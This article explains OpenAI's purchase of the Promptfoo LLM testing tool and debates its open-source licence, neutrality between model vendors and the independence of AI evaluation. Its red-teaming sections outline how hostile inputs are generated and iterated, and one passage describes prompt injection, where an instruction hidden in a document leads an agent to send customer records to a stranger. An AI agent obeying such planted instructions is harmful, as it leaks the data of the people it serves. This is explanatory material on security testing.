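# Promptfoo under OpenAI: its open-source licence and its neutrality between AI models

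## What Promptfoo does and what OpenAI promised

Promptfoo is an open-source program for testing software built on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers write questions and the answers they would accept, then test one or more models against them. They also use it to attack their own applications and find weaknesses before outsiders do. Ian Webster, an engineer, began it as a side project while working at the chat company Discord, and in 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, announced that it was buying the company.

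OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a tool that other firms use to choose between OpenAI's models and those of its rivals. Promptfoo's founders and OpenAI both promised to keep the program open source, and the founders also promised to keep supporting other companies' models. The scope of those promises depends partly on which parts of a test the user writes and which parts Promptfoo supplies.

### How a comparison runs

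An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that feeds set inputs to a model or application and scores the outputs against fixed criteria. A Promptfoo user describes the whole eval in one text file. The file below follows the pattern of Promptfoo's guide *GPT vs Claude vs Gemini*, but uses newer models and a different riddle.

```yaml
prompts:
  - 'Solve this riddle in one sentence: {{riddle}}'

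providers:
  - openai:gpt-6-luna
  - google:gemini-3.8-flash
  - anthropic:messages:claude-sonnet-5

defaultTest:
  options:
    provider: openai:gpt-6-sol

tests:
  - vars:
      riddle: 'What gets wetter the more it dries?'
    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: towel
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: Gives a single answer and no apology
```

The first block holds the prompt, with a blank in double braces that each test fills in. The second lists the providers, Promptfoo's word for the models or application endpoints under test. The user needs an account key for each company on the list. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, the tool supports more than 60 providers. Users can also add models running on their own machines, connect an application through their own code, and give each provider its own prompt and settings.

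Each entry under "tests" is a test case, which contains a value for the blank and usually some assertions. An assertion is a rule that decides whether one output passes. The first one here checks for the word "towel", ignoring capitalisation. It is ordinary code, so it always gives the same result for the same text. Other code checks can require valid JSON (a standard data format) or run JavaScript that the user has written. A looser kind of assertion measures how similar an output is in meaning to a reference phrase and passes anything above a chosen threshold.

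Checking the second assertion requires judgement, so Promptfoo sends the output and the written standard to another language model, the grader. The "defaultTest" block sets the grader. This file specifies an OpenAI model, as does the example in Promptfoo's *Configuration*, so an OpenAI model grades the answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Users can change the grader by editing one line. Assertions are optional, and many users just read the outputs.

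The command `promptfoo eval` starts the run. Promptfoo runs every test case with every prompt on every provider, so this file produces three answers and three grading calls. A larger example in Promptfoo's introductory documentation gives 15 riddles to three models, which takes 45 calls plus grading. A second command, `promptfoo view`, opens the results table in a browser, where the user can compare the answers side by side and see which assertions each one passed. The user can also save the raw results to a file. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison ran another developer's suite this way. He supplied keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one command tested models from all three.

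The guide's comparison shows how much the result depends on the person writing the file. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all solved its riddles. Promptfoo then added two assertions, one failing any reply that took longer than five seconds and one penalising length. The length score fell linearly from 1 at 100 characters or fewer to 0 at 1,000 or more, so an answer of 550 characters scored 0.5. Gemini, the slowest of the three, now sometimes failed, although its answers were no worse than before. Anyone who opened the file could see the added assertions.

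### How red teaming differs

OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page of its developer documentation, distinguishes evals, which measure whether a system behaves as intended, from red teaming, which probes how it behaves under adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. Promptfoo users write the questions for an ordinary eval, but the tool generates most of them for a red-team run.

The user first describes the target, meaning the application under attack, and its purpose. Promptfoo's *Getting started* guide for red teaming uses the example of a travel agent for people on a budget, whose users should not be able to see information about other customers or employees. The user then picks plugins, each of which generates hostile inputs for one kind of risk, such as leaking personal data. Strategies then wrap those inputs in particular forms of attack, from a simple encoding that disguises the text to a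 conversation over many turns. A typical run produces several hundred inputs. The final report groups the failures by type and severity, and includes the exchanges that caused them and suggested fixes.

In the more elaborate attacks, the inputs also change during the run. Promptfoo's *Architecture* page describes a loop in which the program on the user's machine requests an attack from Promptfoo's cloud service, tries it on the target and assesses the response. If the attack fails, the program generates a follow-up based on the earlier attempts, and it continues until an attack succeeds or it reaches a limit. A language model does much of the grading here too. Some of this work is hosted inference, meaning that tests are generated or graded on Promptfoo's servers, so a red-team run can depend on the company in a way that the riddle file does not.

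### The company and its users

Webster has given much the same reason for building the tool since the start. At Discord he led a team that released language-model products to the public (200 million users, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*), and he found that existing security tools could not test them. He wrote the first version on nights and weekends. D'Angelo joined him from Smile Identity, an identity-verification firm where he was head of AI. When Promptfoo announced a $5 million seed round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Webster wrote that the best evaluation tools would rest on transparency and interoperability, "not opaqueness and proprietary lock-in".

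Promptfoo then became an open-core business, with a free, open-source command-line tool and a paid product with closed features. Webster launched the paid platform on 21 August 2024, according to a copy of the launch post's source file from Promptfoo (2024). In *Promptfoo for Enterprise*, Webster wrote that it would offer large companies continuous monitoring, issue tracking, shared test libraries, single sign-on and the option of running everything on their own infrastructure.

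The paid tiers differ from the free one mainly in those team features and in volume. In a September 2026 copy of Promptfoo's pricing page, *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, the free tier includes every evaluation feature and every model provider but caps red teaming at 10,000 probes a month. A probe is one request to the target. Promptfoo says it set the cap because certain plugins need inference to generate and grade their tests. Larger customers can buy more probes.

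In July 2025 the company raised another $18.4 million in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners. By the time of the sale it had 23 staff. The Next Web puts its total funding at $23.4 million, which matches the sum of the two rounds. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) gives $23.6 million.

Published figures for Promptfoo's users vary widely, even within a single week. The founders gave one set in July 2025 (Webster and D'Angelo, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*) and another when they announced the sale (Webster and D'Angelo, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*). Insight Partners' July press release about the same funding round, *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), was more cautious than the founders' post. The analyst Mitch Ashley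 gave a different number in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* (2026), two days after the sale became public.

| Date | Source | Developers | Fortune 500 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Promptfoo, seed round | over 25,000 | no count |
| July 2025 | Webster and D'Angelo | over 125,000 | "more than 30" and "40+" in the same post |
| July 2025 | Insight Partners | over 100,000 | more than 30 |
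| March 2026 | Webster and D'Angelo | over 350,000 ever; 130,000 active each month | teams at more than 25% |
| March 2026 | Ashley | over 150,000 | more than 25% |
| August 2026 | Promptfoo, company page | over 300,000 | no count |

The figures differ mostly because they were taken on different dates and count different things. At one point in the founders' post, the July 2025 figure of 125,000 refers to people who had downloaded the tools, so the comparable March figure is the 350,000 who had ever used them. That is nearly a threefold rise in under eight months. The 130,000 monthly users are a separate measure, and the number is close to the July total only by coincidence. Much of the confusion in March arose because The Next Web reported the sale with the July numbers. Ashley's 150,000 fits neither measure, and the company page's 300,000 may be an older figure that nobody updated.

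The Fortune 500 figures also changed meaning. In July 2025 the founders counted companies running Promptfoo in production. The March figure, a quarter of the Fortune 500 (125 companies), covers any company where teams "rely on it", which might include one where a single team uses the free tool. Nearly all these figures come from Promptfoo or its investors, who don't explain how they counted, so they are better evidence that Promptfoo is widely used than of exactly how widely.

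Some of those users build rival models. An April 2026 copy of Promptfoo's GitHub page, where it publishes its code, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users. Anthropic has also published a nine-lesson course on evaluations that teaches the tool.

### The sale

OpenAI launched Frontier, its platform for businesses to build and run AI agents, on 5 February 2026. On 9 March, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Promptfoo, and both companies confirmed it the same day. Neither disclosed the price.

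In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave Frontier as the reason. It planned to build automated security testing into the platform, make finding and fixing risks part of how customers develop agents, and give customers records for auditors and regulators. Webster and D'Angelo described a deeper integration, with Promptfoo's core technology working "within the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI.

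The deal was still subject to closing conditions on 9 March. The next day Willkie (2026), the law firm acting for Insight Partners, wrote that it "is representing" its client in the sale. Neither buyer nor seller seems to have published a closing date, but the project's README, the front page of its code repository, narrows it down. A mirrored copy includes a note from Promptfoo, added under D'Angelo's name and dated 16 March 2026, that the company "has joined OpenAI". A banner on Promptfoo's website had the same words by 30 March, and the official README included the words "now part of OpenAI" by 17 April. The founders had written in the future tense on 9 March, so the sale very probably closed between then and 16 March.

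### The wording of the promises

OpenAI and the two founders made four statements about the open-source project when the sale became public. They overlap without matching.

OpenAI was most specific about the licence in a post on X. According to The Next Web, it pledged there that Promptfoo would remain open source under its current licence and that existing customers would keep their support. The current licence is the MIT licence, a short permissive text that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the code if they keep the notice. A promise only to stay open source would have left OpenAI free to move to another open-source licence with much heavier conditions.

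The formal announcement is less specific. OpenAI wrote that it would "continue building the open-source project" while developing the features for large companies inside Frontier. It did not name a licence or mention testing other companies' models. "Continue building" commits OpenAI to some further work on the public version, but OpenAI did not specify how much, or whether new features would appear there or only in Frontier.

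The promise about rival models came from the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, who wrote that they would maintain the open-source suite as a tool "for any AI model or application" and that Promptfoo would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". The first phrase is broad, since a user can in principle connect anything, but a "diverse range" need not include every provider, or any particular one. The founders also said the suite would remain open source, without naming the licence.

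D'Angelo went further on the discussion site Hacker News, where he posts as dangelosaurus. He brought up the open-source project himself, writing that the code would "stay public under the same license", that support for multiple providers would continue, and that the team would "keep reviewing PRs and cutting releases". PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to the code, often from people outside the company. Of the four statements, only his covers the routine work that keeps a project usable. A repository can stay public under the MIT licence for years while nobody reads contributions or fixes bugs. He promised to review contributions, but not to accept them. One reader still asked whether teams building on Claude or Gemini were about to lose their independent testing tool.

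Promptfoo filled some of the gaps after the announcement. Its README note of 16 March named the MIT licence, and its GitHub profile now says that community contributions "remain welcome" and that support for multiple providers and models will continue. These statements carry slightly more weight than the founders' post because Promptfoo published them as part of OpenAI, but its maintainers can edit them at any time.

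The statements about models cover only multi-provider support, the technical ability to test models from many companies. Nobody at OpenAI or Promptfoo promised vendor neutrality, which also requires that neither the tool's design nor its owner's interests favour one company's models. Promptfoo could keep every connection to Claude and Gemini working and still choose defaults that suit GPT, or add support for a new OpenAI model months before a competitor's.

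The statements also lack the terms that would make them enforceable or lasting. None gives a duration. The closest is the phrase "free forever", which the founders used of the open-source tools in July 2025 and Promptfoo still used of the free tier in September 2026, but that concerns price. None sets up a governing body, such as a foundation or a board with outside members, to decide on the licence or the treatment of rival models, so OpenAI makes those decisions. None offers a remedy if OpenAI publishes later versions on different terms or lets support for a competitor lapse. In that case, users could point to what OpenAI and the founders wrote in March 2026, and they would keep whatever rights the MIT licence gives them in the code already released.

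## The case for OpenAI's ownership

The founders argued that the sale would make Promptfoo better at finding faults, and OpenAI argued that companies would build safer agents if the tests were part of its platform. Supporters also expect Promptfoo to treat rival models fairly, though no contract requires it, because a comparison tool that covers only one company's models would lose its users and because anyone can read Promptfoo's code.

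### Money, staff and research

Promptfoo's engineering team was smaller than its staff of 23, which included sales and operations. Webster and D'Angelo wrote that OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research "at the model and inference layers", and they called the sale the fastest path for their work. The model layer is the trained network, and the inference layer is the hardware and software that run it for each request. An outside tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. A team inside OpenAI could ask the researchers who trained the model why an attack works and learn of attacks that OpenAI has found but not published.

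Promptfoo also pays for the hosted inference used in red teaming. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, warned that this cost could reduce Promptfoo's profit margins as customers scan more agents more often. OpenAI runs its own models and can supply that inference at cost.

Staying independent had also become harder. According to Sacra, Check Point bought Promptfoo's competitor Lakera, SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security, and Cisco bought Robust Intelligence and built its AI Defense product around it. Promptfoo would have had to compete with companies that sell AI testing alongside their other security products. A bank that already buys security software from Cisco, for example, can add AI testing without vetting a new supplier.

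But Promptfoo had raised $18.4 million eight months earlier, so it was probably not short of cash. A sale to a security company such as Check Point, SentinelOne or Cisco would have brought money and staff without the same conflict of interest, because these companies don't compete with Anthropic or Google to sell general-purpose models. Promptfoo needed a buyer like OpenAI only for access to model research.

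The argument also assumes that OpenAI will spend its resources on the public program. It can afford to. Sacra puts Promptfoo's valuation in July 2025 at about $85.5 million, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites an estimate of about $119 million from the data firm PitchBook. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about $109 million a day, roughly Promptfoo's whole value.

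OpenAI was also still far from profitable, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and a free tool that helps people choose Claude would be easy to cut. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CRN, D'Angelo wrote that the team would "continue building inside OpenAI Frontier" while maintaining the open-source project. If the same people do both jobs, the public tool gains only when OpenAI hires more people or when work done for Frontier also reaches the public code.

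### Testing where companies build agents

In its launch post for Frontier, OpenAI (2026) described agents that work across a company's data warehouses, customer records and ticketing tools, each with its own identity and permissions. A fault in such an agent can do more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a document, and an agent that reads it might send customer records to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, is first on OpenAI's list of risks that the built-in tests are meant to catch. The list also includes data leaks, misuse of tools and breaches of company policy.

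Frontier already holds information that engineers have to supply to a separate testing program. Suppose a retailer gives its refund agent access to a new payments tool. Frontier would have a record of the change, so it could start a red-team run at once, aim the attacks at the new tool and block the launch if the agent paid a refund it should have refused. With a separate program, an engineer has to notice the change, update the description of the target and start the run, and busy teams skip steps like these.

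Buyers seem to want this. Ashley cites research by his firm, Futurum, in which 78% of chief information officers named governance, compliance and data security as the top barriers to expanding AI. He called such tests "the conditions enterprises set before agents touch production systems" in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, made a related case for a single platform, based on her time running the delivery company Instacart. Her teams there spent months integrating each AI tool they chose, and the tools still didn't work together, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*.

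Early testing probably doesn't require ownership. As an independent company, Promptfoo had already built an extension that scans code whenever a developer saves a file, and a GitHub check that comments on proposed changes before anyone merges them. OpenAI says other firms can connect their software to Frontier through open standards, so Promptfoo could presumably have done the same. Ownership matters more for the deeper work the founders described, inside the models and the systems that run them.

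The integration also mainly benefits Frontier's customers. A developer who compares GPT with Claude on a laptop gains from it only if the improvements reach the open-source version. The integration is a good reason for OpenAI to buy Promptfoo, but it has little bearing on whether the tool will treat other companies' models fairly.

### The commercial reason to support rivals

Whether Promptfoo stays neutral between AI models depends largely on what OpenAI stands to gain. In *The "Vibe Check" Era of AI is Dead*, the developer Surve argued that an evaluation tool is useless if it covers only one provider, and that OpenAI knows this. If OpenAI removed support for Claude and Gemini, many users would move to another tool, and OpenAI would lose much of the audience it had paid for.

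Promptfoo's business model supports this argument. Sacra describes the free program as the company's main way of finding customers. Developers adopt it, their teams come to depend on it, and some employers then buy the paid platform. Users also have other options, including garak, a free red-teaming tool that NVIDIA maintains. In *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, Sacra says the danger lies in how companies choose suppliers. Promptfoo still works with all the main providers, but companies that use several models now have a reason to prefer a supplier that isn't part of one model developer's platform.

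OpenAI is replacing its own evaluation product with Promptfoo, which is some evidence that it sees the value of an open tool. In June 2026 it announced the end of Evals, a service that developers ran from OpenAI's dashboard, and its *Deprecations* set the shutdown for 30 November. In a migration guide, OpenAI (2026) directed Evals customers to Promptfoo, where they can keep the test file beside their own code and add a rival's model with one line. A company that mainly wanted to lock developers in might have moved Promptfoo's users to its dashboard instead. But closing Evals also saved OpenAI the cost of running two products, and the customers who moved still use a tool that OpenAI owns.

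OpenAI could also make money by steering, meaning by using Promptfoo to nudge people towards GPT models and Frontier. A rough calculation shows how little of that it would take to outweigh Promptfoo's own sales. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that business customers bring in half of its revenue, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). At the third-quarter rate that is $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year. Promptfoo's sales are not public, but suppose they equalled its entire July 2025 valuation every year, which is almost certainly too generous:

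$85.5 million ÷ $20 billion ≈ 0.43%

The income from Promptfoo is too small on its own to keep OpenAI neutral. If steering raised OpenAI's business revenue by more than 0.43%, the gain would exceed Promptfoo's entire sales, so OpenAI would come out ahead even if every paying Promptfoo customer left. Frontier deployments can be large, and HP is extending the platform across customer service, software development, employee workflows and internal operations, according to *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* (Abdullahi, 2026).

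Trust in the tool is worth more to OpenAI than that income. Ashley expects Promptfoo to speed up Frontier's sales by clearing the security checks that delay large contracts. This works only if customers and their auditors believe the results. If they suspected OpenAI of testing its own agents less strictly, they would ask someone else for a second test, delaying the contract again. By the same arithmetic, a scandal that reduced OpenAI's business revenue by 1% would cost it $200 million a year.

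Frontier gives OpenAI another reason to test rivals' products well. OpenAI says the platform works with agents that customers build themselves, buy from OpenAI or bring from other vendors, and Simo said that OpenAI was "not going to build everything ourselves". If a customer runs another company's agent on Frontier, OpenAI needs to be able to test it. However, VentureBeat reported around the launch that OpenAI had not made clear whether it would open Frontier to other vendors' models, and the launch post advertises fast access to OpenAI's own models.

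OpenAI probably earns more from a trusted tool than it would from crude steering, such as removing Claude. Users would notice that the same day, and most of those who wanted Claude would change tools before they changed models. Few users would leave over quieter steering, such as slanted defaults, slow support for rivals' new models, or a link to Frontier beside each failed test, and some might buy more from OpenAI. The commercial argument is therefore a good reason to expect Promptfoo to keep supporting rival models, but a weak reason to expect it to treat them equally. Even that support could shrink, since Ashley thinks OpenAI's plans for Frontier may create pressure to restrict it.

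### Tools that competitors already share

Software companies build on tools their competitors own. Google and outside contributors maintain Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser. Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi also use it, according to Infosecurity's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, said in February 2026 that he wanted a similar arrangement for his project. Two days later he announced he was joining OpenAI.

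Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, is a closer match because Microsoft publishes its source code under the MIT licence, as Promptfoo does. Cursor, an AI coding tool that competes with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, is built on a copy of Visual Studio Code.

These arrangements have lasted partly because the owners make their money elsewhere. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and benefits when websites work well in any browser. Microsoft gives its editor away and sells cloud computing and subscriptions to the developers who use it. Another reason is that the licences let competitors keep and change the code. Microsoft, for example, has enough engineers to maintain its own version of Chromium if Google makes changes it can't accept.

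Google and Microsoft still kept some advantages for themselves. In 2021 Google cut other Chromium browsers off from the service that syncs bookmarks and passwords through a Google account. Microsoft's terms reserve its extension marketplace for its own products, so makers of rival editors need another source of extensions. Both companies left the code open but restricted a service that ran on their servers. OpenAI could do the same with Promptfoo's hosted inference.

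Anthropic and Google could easily afford to maintain their own copies of Promptfoo, so they at least have a way out. The other condition fits less well because OpenAI makes its money from the models that Promptfoo compares, whereas Chromium doesn't rank Google's products against Microsoft's and Visual Studio Code doesn't grade Cursor. The two precedents are good evidence that companies will use a competitor's code, but much weaker evidence that they will trust a competitor's test scores.

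### Code that anyone can read

Promptfoo's supporters have long linked trust in the tool to its public code. When the sale became public, Zane Lackey of Andreessen Horowitz praised the team for "building in the open and earning deep trust". That openness could now restrain OpenAI. If someone at OpenAI changed a scoring rule to favour GPT, the public repository would show the change, its date and the account that made it. The repository already holds more than 8,000 changes, and anyone can compare two versions line by line.

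Some of the people who can check Promptfoo's code for bias have a strong reason to do so. The Next Web counted over 248 contributors and reported, from Promptfoo's website, that teams at Anthropic and Google use the tool. Engineers at those companies know their models well, and their employers would lose sales if Promptfoo marked those models down unfairly. The engineers could find the faulty line of code, rerun the test without it and publish both results. A closed-source testing product would be harder to check this way, even if its owner sold no models.

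Reading Promptfoo's code can reveal a bias only if the bias is in the public part and somebody looks for it. Outsiders can't read the programs behind Promptfoo's hosted inference. Bias can also come from the model that grades the answers. According to a newsletter from the startup TinyFish, the default red-team grader runs on GPT-5. Anyone reading the code can see which model does the grading, but they would have to run experiments to learn whether it favours answers from its own model family, and those experiments might not detect a bias reliably.

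Finding a bias is also easier than removing it for everyone. Users can quickly change the grader in their own files, but OpenAI decides what goes into the official version that most people install. If OpenAI refused a correction, its critics could publish a fork, an independent version of the project built from a copy of its code. TinyFish objects that the contributors and the large companies using Promptfoo would not automatically follow. A fork would have to win them over while OpenAI continued to publish the version they already use.

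## The case against a model developer owning the test

Most people who rely on a test result never read the code behind it. A developer runs Promptfoo to find faults in an application, and the developer's employer may show the results to a regulator, an insurer or a customer's security team as evidence of proper testing. Critics of the sale worry mainly about using the results as evidence. Even if Promptfoo finds as many faults under OpenAI as it did before, regulators, insurers and customers might trust its results less.

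OpenAI plans to sell both the tests and the test records as part of Frontier. A company that has to show outsiders that its OpenAI agent is safe could therefore get the model, the tests and the records from OpenAI.

### A bank with an OpenAI agent

Suppose a bank builds an agent on a GPT model to answer customers' questions and move money between their accounts. Before launch, its engineers use Promptfoo to generate 400 hostile inputs. The agent fails 12 of them, for example by revealing another customer's balance. The engineers fix the faults and rerun the inputs, and the agent passes all 400.

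The 12 failures are as useful after the purchase as before it, because each comes with a transcript in which anyone at the bank can see the agent give away the balance.

The clean second run is harder to interpret. It shows that these 400 attacks failed and that the grader flagged nothing. Its value depends on how hard the attacks were and how strict the grader was, which a bank examiner can't tell from the agent's refusals. Before the purchase, the bank could say that the attacks came from a company that sold no models. Now they come from the company that sold the bank its model and earns more if the agent launches.

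*OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives two ways a bank might describe testing its OpenAI deployment. The bank could say it used "an independent evaluation tool" or "an evaluation tool OpenAI acquired this week". The test could be the same in both cases, but the bank can no longer truthfully make the first claim, whatever Promptfoo's engineers do.

The post appeared on the day of the announcement and gives no credentials for its author, so it should be judged only on its reasoning. Its point about wording is sound, but its advice on alternatives is weaker. It recommends garak as a tool that no model developer owns, but garak's owner, NVIDIA, publishes the Nemotron language models.

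The first sentence also overstated how independent the testing was. The bank wanted to launch the agent, and its own staff described the agent to Promptfoo, picked the plugins, ran the tests and decided what to report. Only the toolmaker was independent, and OpenAI's purchase ended that. The loss matters most to a bank that had no other outside check.

### Bias, incentive and appearance

Critics of the sale may be claiming that OpenAI has biased Promptfoo, that it has a reason to, or that buyers will suspect bias. Each claim needs different evidence.

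Hardly anyone alleges actual bias. *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* concedes that the tool "may run identically" and that its security team may keep full day-to-day independence. TinyFish's newsletter criticises the deal but gives no example of a test that Promptfoo scored unfairly. Evidence of bias would have to come from the public code or from experiments.

TinyFish's newsletter makes the argument from incentives most fully. It says that whoever owns the testing tool influences which benchmarks matter, which failures come to light and what counts as safe enough, and it calls this influence "subtler than skewing results, and harder to detect from outside". The newsletter names no author and TinyFish has products to sell, but the argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

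That could happen through the choice of which plugins to write first, since Promptfoo's team can't write one for every risk at once. Suppose one proposed plugin would expose a fault common in GPT agents and another would expose a fault common in agents built on other models. A manager at OpenAI could prioritize the second without falsifying anything, and could probably defend the choice. After two years of such choices, Promptfoo would test rivals' weak points thoroughly and OpenAI's only lightly. Reviewers of the public code would find no biased line, because the bias would lie in which plugins were never written.

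Users can write their own plugins, and outsiders can propose them for the official version, so OpenAI doesn't fully control what Promptfoo tests. TinyFish itself accepts that building the tests into Frontier would lead to more testing, and a test from an interested owner is better than none. But OpenAI still has an incentive to favour its own models, even if it never acts on it, and that incentive is strongest where favouritism would be hardest to detect.

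Promptfoo can lose customers by appearing biased, even if OpenAI never acts on the incentive. Sacra sees the main risk as "procurement trust, not product compatibility". It expects security and purchasing departments to have more say than developers, and these departments have to justify their choice of supplier. A company that uses models from several developers could reject Promptfoo without any evidence of bias, though one that uses only OpenAI's models may find the tests bundled with Frontier good enough.

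Sacra names Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security as the likely winners. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025, and Zscaler bought SPLX. Both buyers are security companies without OpenAI's conflict of interest, but they have a different one, because they sell protection against attacks and so gain when a test finds many problems.

Sacra's forecast is plausible but untested. Sacra cites no lost contracts and no survey of buyers, and its *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo for Agent Security* makes the milder claim that the technology "may look less neutral" to companies that use several models. Tech Jacks Solutions, a minor commentary site, also expects competing tools to advertise their independence.

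Anthropic's decision to hand over Petri is better evidence that appearances matter. Anthropic had developed Petri, a set of tests for tendencies such as deception, and used it to assess its own Claude models. It then passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, saying this would help keep the tool independent of any AI lab, so that its results would be "seen as neutral and credible". Petri was already open source, and the UK's AI Security Institute was already using it. Anthropic evidently thought this was not enough while a model developer ran the project. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had an interest in looking good, but it also gave up control of its own tool.

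### Auditors and credit ratings

*OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* compares the deal to an audit firm buying a stake in a company it audits. The comparison is backwards, because here the company being tested bought the maker of the testing tool. TinyFish instead uses two historical cases. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it other services, which made up more than half of the fees Enron paid it. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts risked losing both the audit and the non-audit fees. Credit rating agencies were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, so a strict agency could lose business to a more generous one. Many of the high ratings given to mortgage securities turned out to be worthless in the 2008 financial crisis.

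TinyFish concludes from these cases that commercial pressure gradually changed what the auditors and agencies examined closely, without anyone having to act in bad faith. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because ownership is a closer tie than fees. Andersen could have refused Enron's demands and lost a client, whereas Promptfoo's staff would be refusing the employer that sets their priorities and pay.

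However, Promptfoo differs from an auditor, who signs an opinion on a company's accounts that investors have to trust because they can't inspect the books themselves. In an ordinary eval, Promptfoo's users set the test and can read every answer. OpenAI also tells customers moving from its old Evals product to check any grader they rebuild in Promptfoo before relying on it, especially if it uses a language model.

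For these evals, Promptfoo is more like a spreadsheet. A firm that audits Microsoft can still do its sums in Excel, and US rules on auditor independence make an exception for firms that buy a client's products as ordinary customers. Excel's ownership doesn't matter because anyone can repeat the sums in another program and get the same answer, and the same is true of an assertion that checks for the word "towel".

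Red teaming is closer to an audit because Promptfoo generates most of the attacks and, in the default setup, its choices also affect which answers count as failures. An auditor similarly decides which accounts to examine and how large an error must be to matter. Another tool would use different attacks and criteria, and might produce a different result. The auditor analogy is therefore fairly good for a default red-team run, particularly when an outsider relies on a clean result, though it is poor for a test that users write themselves.

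After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a public board to oversee auditors and banned them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators supervised rating agencies more closely, but bond issuers still pay for most ratings. TinyFish points out that AI evaluation has no comparable overseer.

### What the rules require of a tool

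Rules on independence generally apply to the people who make a judgement, not to their software. In a financial audit, the firm and the staff on the job can't own shares in the client. For their tools, auditors must instead satisfy themselves that the information is reliable enough to serve as evidence.

The closest equivalent for AI is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises its main conditions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One is that the system provider, the company whose AI is under test, has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Promptfoo's own staff could not meet that condition if they assessed a GPT model. An outside laboratory that used Promptfoo to assess the model could, because OpenAI would own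 the software but not the laboratory.

Bak-Coleman found that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor of the system provider from controlling the evaluator, a gap that matters more for comparisons between models. If Promptfoo's staff assessed Claude, the system provider would be Anthropic, so OpenAI's control of Promptfoo would not break the rule, and Promptfoo would only have to disclose OpenAI's stake. Medicine has stricter rules. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

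Banks have even less guidance. On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from faulty or misused models. The 2011 version said that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. The new guidance covers the validation of products from outside suppliers, according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). But it excludes generative and agentic AI, including models such as GPT that a bank might build on. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), as quoted by American Banker, calls such models "novel and rapidly evolving".

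A US bank therefore doesn't breach this guidance by testing a GPT agent with OpenAI's tool. Even for the models the guidance covers, regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, according to the accounting firm KPMG, though they can act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices. Regulators also plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, so rules may follow. For now, the bank has no agreed standard for good testing that it can show an examiner it has met, which probably makes the toolmaker's reputation more important.

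### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

OpenAI supports independent assessment of its own models. It wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. On 16 November 2026 it announced that staff from four organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company as "embedded assessors".

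The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is normally a required wait before someone moves between a company and the body that assesses it, so that assessors have less reason to please a possible employer. AEF-1's employment question is narrower because it covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. Bak-Coleman cites an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company and could still correctly answer "No" to that question.

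Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of the nonprofit's six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It has editorial control of its report and will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings.

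OpenAI keeps considerable power under these terms. It approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for the removal of confidential material. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's terms limit redactions further by barring OpenAI from requesting one simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

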